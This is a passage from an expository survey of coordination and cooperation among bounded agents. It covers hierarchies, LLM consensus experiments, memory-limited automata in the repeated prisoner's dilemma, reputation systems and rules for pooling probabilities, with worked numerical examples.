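Hierarchies can also arise from limits on deliberation. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018), each unit is penalized for moving away from its default policy, as in the free-energy model, and all units share one utility function. Suppose there are eight equally likely situations, each with a different best action. A unit that halves the possibilities at each step needs three steps to find the right one, so a unit limited to two steps can't always choose correctly. But a coordinator can use one step to pick between two experts, each with a default policy suited to four of the situations, and the chosen expert can find the best action in two more. The coordinator never needs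 to know the best action. Gottwald and Braun compared many structures and found that specialists with coordinators above them generally performed best across a wide range of tasks and limits.

According to *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, decentralising decisions within a hierarchy lets an organisation grow larger, but only up to a limit. Each level adds delay, and eventually the top office's work is worth less than the office costs to run. The best hierarchy is also smaller when the environment changes faster, because information loses its value sooner.

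### Groups without a coordinator

The units in Gottwald and Braun's model all have the same goal. Kárný, Guy and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperation via sharing of probabilistic elements*, start from agents with their own aims and limited abilities. They observe that large human groups are mostly flat, with each member dealing directly with only a few neighbours, and they take this as their model. Firms and armies are hierarchical, but even there most people deal regularly with only a few others.

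Their agents use fully probabilistic design, so each picks the strategy whose resulting distribution over behaviour diverges least from its ideal one. An agent's beliefs and aims are therefore both probability distributions, and it can send either to its neighbours in the same form. The neighbours decide how to use what they receive, and no one has to collect everyone's distributions. The report and a journal article by Kárný, Guy and colleagues, *Cooperation via sharing of probabilistic information*, develop a systematic way to use the received distributions.

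An agent that deals with six neighbours, at 1,000 steps each, uses 6,000 steps whether the group has 20 members or 20 million. A group of 10,000 such agents uses 60 million steps in total, compared with about 100 billion if every member dealt directly with every other.

Kárný and Alizadeh (2018), in *Towards Fully Probabilistic Cooperative Decision Making*, developed a version for selfish agents that share their aims with one another. They report that processing the shared aims adds negligibly to an agent's deliberation. Their simulation results were encouraging and confirmed that an agent can control its cooperation using feedback specific to itself.

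A small workload for each agent doesn't guarantee that the whole group coordinates well, because information may take a long time to cross it. With six neighbours each, news from one agent can reach at most 4,686 others in five steps and 23,436 in six. Reaching everyone in a group of 10,000 therefore takes at least six steps, even if the links are arranged as well as possible. If the agents form a ring and each deals with the three nearest on either side, it takes 1,667 steps. The 2008 report takes the links as given, so it doesn't address how agents should choose their neighbours.

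### Dunbar's number

The best-known estimate of how many relationships people can maintain is about 150. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived it in the early 1990s from a comparison of primate species. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. Dunbar fitted a line to the data:

log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ r

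Here N is the average group size and r is the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain. For humans r is about 4.1, which gives a group size of 148. A ratio 10 per cent higher would make the predicted group 38 per cent larger. The prediction also extends the line beyond the other primates, because humans have a higher ratio than any of them.

In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the exercise with newer data and statistical methods that allow for how closely species are related. One set of methods gave an average human group size of 69 to 109 people, with 95 per cent intervals running from 4 to 520. Another gave 16 to 42, with intervals running from 2 to 336. They concluded that this approach can't give a meaningful number for humans.

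People may still have a limit of this kind, because the reanalysis shows only that we can't infer it from brain sizes. Even a precise correlation across species wouldn't have shown whether people run out of memory, time or interest when they try to keep up with more friends.

### Consensus among language models

Experimenters can vary group size much more easily with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, than with people. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested ten models released in 2023 and 2024. Each group started evenly split between two meaningless options, so its only task was to agree on one. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' current choices, and asked it to choose.

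In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, within an average of ten updates per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

To explain the difference, let m be the first option's lead as a share of the group. If 30 agents out of 50 support it and 20 don't, m is 0.2. For almost every model, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

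P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. At β = 0, agents choose at random. With a split of 30 to 20, they join the majority with probability 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 3.

When β is below 1, small majorities tend to shrink and the group stays divided. When β is above 1, a lasting majority forms, but a few agents may keep straying from it. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with probability of about e⁻²ᵝ, so a group of N has about Ne⁻²ᵝ dissenters at any time. That number falls below one only if β is above (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

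Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force gets weaker as the group grows. It becomes too weak for full agreement at a critical group size, which was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the level needed at 1,000, the largest size tested. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test tended to have larger critical sizes.

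De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with a figure of about 200 for humans, which they take from Dunbar's work. But Dunbar's figure is for lasting relationships, whereas the models only had to agree on an arbitrary letter, could see everyone's choice, and had no conflicting aims or private information.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that the critical size comes from how the models read the list. The models recognised a 75 to 25 per cent majority in groups of every size, but some had more trouble with a narrow majority when the list was long. When Itkin added the totals for each option to the prompt, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling with group size and the limit disappeared. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, followed narrow majorities at every size without the totals.

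GPT-4o could apparently count well enough. When Itkin asked it only which option was more common, its answers didn't get worse with group size, and De Marzo and colleagues also found that length had little effect in simple counting tasks. The model seems to have applied this ability less reliably when asked which option to support.

Itkin also uses a weaker standard of coordination, a lasting majority instead of full agreement, so a group needs only a β above 1. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9 as groups grew, so it has no critical size by this standard. The formulas above imply that about 97 per cent of its agents would agree in a large group, but that full agreement would become unlikely beyond about 45 agents. A group choosing a shared file format, where a single dissenter could cause trouble, would therefore still face a size limit.

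The effect of the totals is the important result for the partner-limit argument. The totals replace a list of a thousand choices with two numbers, which an ordinary program can calculate with very little computation. The limit applied to agents that had to work through the list themselves.

### Guessing a number together

Agents can find it hard to coordinate in large groups even when they don't keep track of individual partners. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), each player privately picks a number, and the group has 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games also by how much. The paper compares LLMs with 18 human groups from a 2011 experiment, using the same targets and group sizes.

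The table gives the average number of rounds when players knew the size of the error and the models reasoned step by step.

| Players | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Both people and models needed more rounds in larger groups. The averages understate the difference because they count an unsolved game as 15 rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of these games in the largest groups. But only four of the human groups had ten or more players, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

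The difficulty in this game is dividing the correction among the players. If ten players learn that the total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the next total will be 270 too high. On average, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of the error and groups of models about 139 per cent. At those rates, a human group would reduce an error of 30 to about 7, and a group of models would overshoot by about 12.

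Some people avoided the problem by keeping the same number for a whole game. Their share rose from 4 per cent of players in small groups to 19 per cent in the largest, which leaves about 14 players in a group of 17 still adjusting to one another. No model kept its number for a whole game, although Maini and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train another model to do so more often. DeepSeek-V3 was faster than people, however, when players learned only the direction of the error. It took 6.7 rounds, and groups of two or three people took 9.3.

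### When more neighbours help

In some games, extra partners make coordination easier. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, study a version of the stag hunt, where each agent either joins a shared task or plays safe. Playing safe pays 0. Joining pays 1 for each neighbour who also joins, minus θ for each neighbour the agent has, where θ is the difficulty of the task. Agents revise their choices one at a time, and each joins with probability

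1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff from joining))

As in the free-energy model, an agent with a higher β picks the better option more often. Suppose θ is 0.3, β is 1 and all of an agent's neighbours have joined. An agent with two neighbours gains 1.4 by joining and does so 80 per cent of the time, while one with ten neighbours gains 7 and joins 99.9 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding a link between any two agents makes the group more likely to settle on the outcome that the learning process favours. They also show that when every agent has K neighbours, a level of precision inversely proportional to K is always enough for a chosen reliability. For 14 agents with θ = 0.3 and 90 per cent reliability, this precision is 12.2 with two neighbours each and 1.9 with thirteen. If the number of links is fixed and the network is large, the group does best when everyone has about the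 same number of neighbours.

This advantage comes largely from higher stakes. Payoffs add up over neighbours, so an agent with ten neighbours loses five times as much from a mistake as an agent with two, and makes fewer mistakes. If the payoff from joining were the average over neighbours instead of the sum, it would be 0.7 in both cases, and the agent would join only 67 per cent of the time.

The benefit of having more neighbours is less general in an earlier model. In *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2023), each of N agents has K neighbours, and the payoff from joining a task of difficulty θ is the share of neighbours who join minus Kθ/N. More neighbours therefore make the task harder. Zhang and Vasconcelos prove that more neighbours also make coordination more reliable, but when θ is positive, the proof applies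 only if K is above N/(2θ). With 20 agents and a difficulty of 3, each agent needs at least four neighbours for the proof to apply. Below the threshold, their numerical results suggest that extra neighbours make coordination less reliable.

Agents can coordinate reliably on an outcome that is worse for all of them. With four neighbours each in this example, every agent would get 0.4 if all joined and nothing if nobody did. But an agent that joins alone loses 0.6, and the learning process favours the outcome where nobody joins. The same happens in Wang and colleagues' model when θ is between 0.5 and 1. Extra links then make the group more likely to settle on the worse outcome.

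Neither model includes a penalty for links. Suppose each of the 14 agents incurs a penalty of 10 per neighbour and 10 per unit of precision, and uses the amount of precision that guarantees 90 per cent reliability. With two neighbours, an agent's total penalty is 142, made up of 20 for neighbours and 122 for precision. The total falls to 99 with five neighbours and rises to 149 with thirteen. If the penalty per neighbour were 100 instead of 10, an agent would do best with two neighbours, the smallest number that keeps the group connected when every agent has the same number.

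## Limited memory and cooperation between self-interested agents

Agents that want the same outcome only have to coordinate on it. When each agent could gain by not cooperating, limited memory can keep an agent from exploiting its partners, but it can also keep the agent from noticing that its partners are exploiting it.

Suppose two growers, A and B, can help each other at harvest. Each earns 1 on a day without help. Helping costs the helper 1 and is worth 3 to the neighbour. Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and staying at home "defecting". The table lists A's payoff first.

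| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always earns a grower 1 more.

Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't lead ideal players to cooperate. If the harvest lasts 100 days, neither grower has any reason to help on day 100, because no later day depends on it. Both will defect on day 100 whatever happens on day 99, so neither has a reason to help on day 99 either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier day, so each grower ends up with 100 instead of 300.

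### Too few states to count

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), the game theorist Abraham Neyman modelled each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the partner's latest move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, needs two states.

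Two growers who play tit-for-tat for 100 days earn 300 each. The only way to do better against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 days and defect on the last, which earns 301. An automaton needs 100 states for this, 99 that cooperate and one that defects. If it returned to an earlier state before day 100, it would repeat the same cooperating states and never reach the defecting one. An automaton with 99 states could defect on day 99, but it would then earn 4 and 1 on the last two days instead of 3 and 3. Defecting earlier and then cooperating again earns only 4 and 0 over two days. So if both growers are limited to between 2 and 99 states, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the general condition that the automata need at least two states but fewer than the number of rounds.

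The full theorem also covers automata that can count the rounds. This matters because most people can count to 100, so a result limited to automata that can't count wouldn't explain much. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman states that for any whole number k and a large enough number of rounds T, if both automata have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. For k = 3 and a million rounds, that range runs from 100 to 10¹⁸ states.

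An automaton with 10¹⁸ states could easily count to a million, so the players need a way to use up each other's memory. The computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis found one in 1994, and *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, outlines it. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, its "business card". The players then even out any difference in score and cooperate for a while. After that, both play back a combination of the two cards to prove they remember them, then return to cooperating, and they repeat this cycle until the game ends. If either makes a mistake, the other defects from then on.

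A card of 20 moves has about a million possible versions. To remember which one it received, an automaton needs about a million states for each day it can distinguish from the others. With a hundred million states, it can therefore distinguish only about 100 days, which is enough to follow a short repeating cycle but not to count to the thousandth day.

This defence fails if both players have enough memory. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, reports that if both have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states in a game of n rounds, they defect in every round of every equilibrium. For 100 rounds, that takes about 6 × 10²⁹ states. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that one limited player is enough to make cooperation possible. If at least one player has fewer than 2ᶜⁿ states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), then long enough games have an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε per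 round. For ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 6 × 10²² states, more than any real agent would use. But the theorems about limited players show only that cooperative equilibria exist. The growers would still have to agree on one, and always defecting is also an equilibrium.

### Threats that nobody uses

The last round isn't a problem if the game never ends. According to the folk theorem, an endlessly repeated game has many equilibria. These can produce any average payoffs that the players could get by following some schedule, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the growers' game the minimax payoff is 1, so they could cooperate every day, or every other day. If either departs from the schedule, the other defects forever.

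If this punishment works, the growers never use the memory it requires. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who care first about their average payoff and then, between equal payoffs, prefer an automaton with fewer states. Two such players can't both use tit-for-tat. Neither ever enters the defecting state, so each would rather have a one-state automaton that always cooperates. Once one of them makes that change, the other gains by always defecting.

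Rubinstein required that neither player would want a different automaton at any stage of the game, and proved that lasting mutual cooperation then disappears. The players either always defect or take turns, with one helping while the other stays at home. If they take equal turns, each grower averages 2. Taking turns survives because waiting is already part of the schedule, so the threat to keep waiting until help comes takes no extra memory. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused threats to the decay of institutions and abilities that people don't use regularly.

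If the players choose their automata only once, at the start, they can sustain cooperation by carrying out the threat early. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) analysed such equilibria in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, calculated how large the penalty per state can be before cooperation fails. In their simplest construction, both players defect on the first day and then cooperate. A player who sees the other defect goes back to defecting, and cooperates again only after a day on which both defected.

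Let λ be the price of each state per day. Two such growers earn 3 − 2λ a day in the long run. A grower who switched to always defecting would earn 1 and 4 on alternate days, or 2.5 − λ after paying for one state. Cooperation therefore survives if

3 − 2λ ≥ 2.5 − λ, so λ ≤ 0.5

Always cooperating uses no more memory than always defecting, but it earns nothing because the partner never sees the opening defection. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other pair of automata can sustain mutual cooperation at a higher price. With these payoffs, every equilibrium is mutual defection when the price is above 2.

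A price on states can also protect cooperation in games with a known end. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that keeping track of the round takes memory, which may cost more than the last defection earns. In the 100-day game, a grower would need 98 more states than tit-for-tat to gain 1, so a price of just over 0.01 per state for the whole harvest would deter counting. But tit-for-tat's second state must be free, or Rubinstein's objection applies again. If only one grower pays for memory, in one equilibrium that grower plays tit-for-tat and the other defects on the last day. They earn 297 and 301 respectively, far more than the 100 each that ideal players would get.

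A fixed limit on memory helps cooperation by making it impossible for players to count the rounds. A penalty for using memory can also stop them from counting, but it can instead remove the threat of punishment that supports cooperation. Which effect prevails depends on the details of the model. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010), for example, players may choose their automata at random, and they regain all the payoffs of the folk theorem as the penalty for using memory becomes small.

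### Punishing together

With three or more players, even working out the threat can be hard. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with a game played on a map of n points, some joined by lines. Players 1 and 2 each secretly name a point and one of three colours. Player 3 picks one of these two players and guesses that player's point. Player 3 wins 1 if the guess is right, or if the other two gave the same point different colours or two joined points the same colour.

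If a map of n points has a colouring in which joined points always differ, players 1 and 2 can both follow it and choose their points at random. Player 3 then wins with probability 1/n. If no such colouring exists, player 3 can always win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). For ten points, the two values are 0.1 and about 0.103. Calculating the harshest punishment precisely enough to tell these values apart would therefore also determine whether the map has such a colouring, and determining that is NP-hard.

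Borgs and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium that doesn't need the harshest punishment is no easier in general. They add a third player, called the kibitzer, to an ordinary two-player game. The kibitzer points to one player, suggests a different action, and collects whatever that player would have gained by taking it. The other two can avoid losing money to the kibitzer only by playing an equilibrium of the original game. Finding an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game is therefore as hard as finding one for a single round of the two-player game, which is PPAD-complete.

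In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but not its conclusion, because it lets a player deviate in ways that no fast program could compute and assumes that players forget their earlier calculations. They instead study players that run fast programs and have some memory. If secure public-key encryption exists, a fast method can find an approximate equilibrium for these players, where none can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

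The players start by following a fixed schedule. If one deviates, the others use their moves in the game to send each other an encrypted random number. They generate a shared sequence of random-looking choices from this number and use it to punish the deviator forever.

In the map game, players 1 and 2 can use a shared secret to name the same random point in the same colour every time. They never contradict each other, so player 3 has to guess the point and wins with probability 1/n, whether or not the map has a colouring. A player 3 with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and predict the point. The players can find an equilibrium here because all of them, including the one who deserves punishment, have limited computing power. The method also works for large networks in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours.

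### Reciprocity in groups

Between two agents, tit-for-tat punishes a defector without affecting anyone else. But if ten growers share a drainage ditch and one stops maintaining it because a neighbour shirked, that also punishes the eight who didn't. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this problem in 1988 and found that reciprocity becomes very hard to establish as groups grow.

A simplified version shows how quickly this happens. Suppose strict reciprocators keep cooperating only while everyone else in their group does. Compared with a defector, a reciprocator gains 9 if all the other members are also reciprocators, and otherwise loses 1 in the first round. If a share p of the population are reciprocators and groups of n form at random, reciprocators do better on average when pⁿ⁻¹ is above 0.1.

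| Group size | Share of reciprocators needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | 89% |

Reciprocators who tolerate a few defectors are easier to exploit. The group's members need a way to punish only the defector. Better memory would not help, because they already know what happened.

Memory matters more when an agent deals with many partners separately. In a 2011 study, Jeffrey Stevens and colleagues showed participants a series of simulated partners who cooperated or defected, then asked them to recall each partner's last choice. Participants were wrong 10 to 24 per cent of the time, and made more mistakes with more partners. In the researchers' simulations, cooperation could not persist at error rates that high.

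We can see why from the growers' payoffs. Helping costs 1 and being helped is worth 3, so helping pays only if it raises the chance of getting help next time by more than a third. Suppose the neighbour misremembers a share e of the grower's choices and forgives a remembered defection with probability g. Helping raises the chance that the neighbour remembers help from e to 1 − e, and the neighbour's response depends on that memory with probability 1 − g. The condition is therefore

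3(1 − 2e)(1 − g) > 1

| Choices misremembered | Long-run cooperation with no forgiveness | Long-run cooperation with g = 1/3 | Helping pays if g is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 86% | 0.58 |
| 24% | 50% | 76% | 0.36 |

Without forgiveness, each mistake sets off retaliation. At an error rate of 10 per cent, two growers who begin by cooperating are down to 55 per cent cooperation after ten rounds. Forgiveness restores most of the lost cooperation, but forgiving too often makes defection profitable, and the more people forget, the less they can forgive before that happens. Once they misremember a third of choices, no level of forgiveness makes helping worthwhile.

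Agents can also mix up their partners. Johannes Reiter and colleagues (2018) modelled "crosstalk", where what one partner does affects how a player treats another. Crosstalk made cooperation harder to maintain, especially in densely connected groups, and players had to be more forgiving than tit-for-tat. In the growers' game, if memory is otherwise perfect but half of a neighbour's responses are to someone else's behaviour, helping is worthwhile only if g is below about a third. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* models a similar mistake, in which a player swaps its memories of a high-stakes game and a low-stakes one.

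### Forgetting in experiments

Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested how limited working memory affects the strategies people use in the repeated game. Some students played without interruption, while others had to look for matching pairs among 32 cards after every round. Without interruption, most students used strategies called Pavlovian, which repeat an action that worked and change one that didn't. The rest used generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. Generous tit-for-tat was more common among students who also had to play the card game. Those who kept to Pavlovian strategies did better in the dilemma but worse at finding pairs, which suggests that both tasks drew on the same memory.

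Later experiments suggest that the kind of memory load matters. In *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015), people used strategies less well when they had to keep updating other information in memory, but not when they only had to hold it. The effect of distraction on cooperation is less consistent. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) found that people who had to classify tones while playing cooperated and punished less. A 2016 experiment by the same researchers, using a different version of the game, found no effect on cooperation.

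Forgetting can also accompany more cooperation. *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* reports an experiment in which people in larger groups cooperated more, but their choices depended less on what each partner had done. Of the six models compared, the best explained both changes by forgetting, without assuming that larger groups made people more generous, though it fitted only slightly better than the next. The memory of a partner's choice was almost gone after about ten trials. Someone who meets ten partners in random order last met each of them about ten trials ago on average, so they would remember little of that partner's choice to reciprocate.

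Agents with a little memory may cooperate more than agents with a lot. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, cooperation rose sharply when players had a minimal memory instead of none, and was highest when they could remember two rounds. In *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel describe a simulated network where agents with very limited memory cooperate more than agents with larger memories. One possible reason is that forgetting an old defection has the same effect as forgiving it. But people who forget defections are easier to exploit, so a high rate of cooperation in an experiment doesn't show that cooperation would last if more defectors joined.

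People also save memory by remembering only the exceptions. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* reports that people best remember whichever type of partner is rarer, cheaters or cooperators. In a village of 100 with five cheaters, a grower could remember five names and trust everyone else. This strategy saves little memory when cheaters and cooperators are equally common.

### Sharing the record

Agents can also share what they remember. If 1,000 growers each keep their own record of every other grower, they need 999,000 records, while a shared public list needs only 1,000. The list also deters cheating better, because without it a grower could cheat each of the other 999 once before they had all learned to refuse to deal with that grower.

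Reputation can support cooperation even in groups, where reciprocity is harder to sustain. *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes an experiment that alternated a group game with one in which players needed a good reputation to receive help. Players kept contributing to the group because shirking would have damaged their reputations. Refusing to help a shirker in the second game punishes only the shirker, which avoids the problem Boyd and Richerson identified.

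Groups can also cooperate stably if members can pay to fine free-riders, but fines and the cost of imposing them use up much of the gain. According to the encyclopedia, punishment produced a net gain only after many rounds. Relying on reputation costs less than fining when refusing to help saves the refuser money, but someone still has to watch what people do, report it honestly and keep the record.

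Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed in 1990 how an institution could cover these costs, using medieval trade fairs as their example. In their model, a judge keeps a record of traders who cheated and didn't pay compensation. Traders pay to check a partner's record before each deal, and only those who have checked can bring a complaint afterwards, which gives them a reason to pay and keeps the record useful. With the growers' payoffs, an honest deal earns each side 2 more than mutual defection, so the fee and any other costs must total less than 2 per deal.

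A shared record can also spread mistakes. *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?* studied people who learned which players were cooperators and which were cheaters, then recalled them in groups of three. Remembering together improved their memory, but it could pass false information from one person to another. If 100 neighbours each have a separate 10 per cent chance of remembering an honest grower as a cheater, about ten of them will refuse to help that grower. If they all rely on one record with the same error rate, all 100 will refuse to help about one honest grower in ten and will help the rest.

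## Rules for combining several agents' probabilities

A shared record of who cheated contains yes-or-no facts, but agents who share uncertain beliefs need a pooling rule, a formula that combines their probabilities into one. Several reasonable-looking rules give different results even when there are only two agents and one question.

### Two reports and three answers

Suppose growers A and B both start with a probability of 0.5 for frost tonight. Each then looks at some evidence, and A reports 0.8 and B reports 0.6. A neighbour wants to combine the two reports.

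Linear pooling takes a weighted average. For any event X and agents 1 to n,

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X)

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the neighbour gets 0.70.

Geometric pooling multiplies the agents' probabilities for each state s, after raising each probability to the power of the agent's weight. A constant c then makes the results add up to 1:

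P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

With equal weights, the geometric pool first computes √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.693, for frost and √(0.2 × 0.4), or about 0.283, for no frost. Dividing 0.693 by the sum of these values gives a pooled probability of frost of about 0.71. The linear and geometric rules differ much more when an agent is certain. If B had reported 0 instead of 0.6, the linear pool would be 0.4, but the geometric pool would be 0 whatever A reported.

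The supra-Bayesian method, which Peter Morris introduced in 1974, treats the reports as evidence. The neighbour needs a prior and a model of how likely each set of reports r₁, …, rₙ is in each state, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(s | r₁, …, rₙ) ∝ P(s) × P(r₁, …, rₙ | s)

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of frost divided by the probability of no frost. The growers started at odds of 1. A ended at 0.8/0.2 = 4, so A's evidence must have been four times as likely if frost was coming as if it wasn't. B ended at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth about frost, the combined odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

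The combined probability is higher than either report because each grower knows a reason to expect frost that the other doesn't. An average can't exceed the highest report.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this kind of rule multiplicative pooling. When all n agents share a prior, it multiplies their reported odds and divides by the prior odds n − 1 times, so the prior counts only once. The result therefore depends on the prior, which neither average uses.

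| Shared prior for frost | Merged probability after reports of 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 |

In the last row, both growers' evidence counted against frost, so together they should be less confident than either is alone.

### How the evidence is related

If the growers saw the same evidence, 0.86 is wrong. If they only interpreted that evidence differently, Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling, which gives 0.71. If A saw everything B saw and more, B's report adds no information and the answer is 0.80. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, compare this last case to an intelligence agency whose head reads every report while each officer sees only some. They see no problem with using the head's probabilities as the agency's.

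Some kinds of dependence can reverse the answer. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. If 10 per cent of the balls are white, someone who drew a black ball says 0.9 and someone who drew a white one says 0.1. If both report 0.1, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even. Yet both averages are 0.1, and multiplying the odds as if the evidence were independent gives about 0.003.

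Bounded agents with the same data can still learn from each other. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97 per cent confident in a dose and finds that an equally qualified colleague is 96 per cent confident in it. The philosopher David Christensen argues that the first doctor should become more than 97 per cent confident. The doctor may have miscalculated, and a colleague who worked separately provides a check on the calculation. An ideal agent with the same prior and medical notes as the colleague would learn nothing from the colleague.

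### The cost of a full model

The supra-Bayesian method can handle all of these cases if the neighbour's model describes how the reports are related. It can also correct for badly calibrated agents. Suppose A reports 0.8 on half of all frosty nights and on a quarter of the others. That report is only twice as likely on a frosty night as on a frost-free one, so it multiplies the odds of frost by 2 instead of 4. If B's report still multiplies them by 1.5, the merged probability is 0.75.

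The difficulty is the size of the model. With ten agents and ten possible reports each, there are 10¹⁰ combinations of reports, and the neighbour needs a probability for each combination in every state. Assumptions about the agents can reduce the number of probabilities to specify.

| Assumption | Entries per state |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000,000 |
| It matters only how many agents make each report, not which ones | 92,378 |
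| Reports are independent given the state | 100 |

A modern computer can store ten billion numbers, but finding their values is infeasible. Recording just one set of reports for each entry, at one set a night, would take 27 million years. Dietrich and List write that it is unclear where such a rich model could come from, or how a group could agree on it.

Assuming that agents' evidence is independent makes their probabilities easier to combine, but it can cause a large error. If ten growers each raise their probability of an event from 0.5 to 0.6, assuming independence gives a merged probability of 0.98. If they all did so because they read the same forecast, the merged probability should still be 0.6.

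Other supra-Bayesian models lead to short formulas. Kalenkovich's (2010) thesis *Sdílení pravděpodobnostní informace bayesovských agentů* ("Sharing of probabilistic information among Bayesian agents"), supervised by Miroslav Kárný, derives one for distributions over finitely many outcomes. This formula is a shifted arithmetic mean, which differs from the ordinary linear pool.

### What a pooling rule should preserve

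A group that can't build a full model has to choose a simpler rule. Theorists usually compare such rules by stating conditions, or axioms, that a good rule should meet. The table leaves out dictatorships, which always copy one agent.

| Condition | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all agents have the same distribution, the pool is that distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pooled probability of an event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |
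| Pooling and then learning shared evidence gives the same result as learning it first | No | Yes | Only if the evidence simply rules out some states |
| The same holds for evidence that only one agent receives | No | No | Yes |
| Events that every agent considers independent stay independent | No | No | No |

The first condition, unanimity, suits only agents who share their evidence. If two growers who started at 0.5 both reach 0.8 on independent evidence, the merged probability should be 0.94. Multiplicative pooling handles private evidence correctly but overcounts noisy shared evidence. If both growers hear the same alarm and it quadruples each one's odds, the pooled odds rise sixteenfold instead of fourfold.

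Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that the second condition is equivalent to agreement with marginal probabilities, which means that adding or removing detail in the list of possibilities never changes the pooled probability of an event. Elkin and Pettigrew show how geometric pooling fails this condition. Two forecasters both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. If the group pools only "rain" and "no rain", the pooled probability of no rain is 0.5. If it pools all three possibilities, that probability is about 0.515, so whoever draws up the list can influence the result even when nobody's opinion about whether it will rain has changed.

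This condition also saves work. The neighbour needs only one number from each grower to find the linear pool's probability of frost. With geometric pooling, the neighbour generally needs each grower's probability for every state, and thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states.

Linear pooling has a different weakness, which appears when the growers learn something new. Suppose they hold these beliefs before the frost alarm has had a chance to sound:

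| | A | B | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and frost | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Alarm and no frost | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
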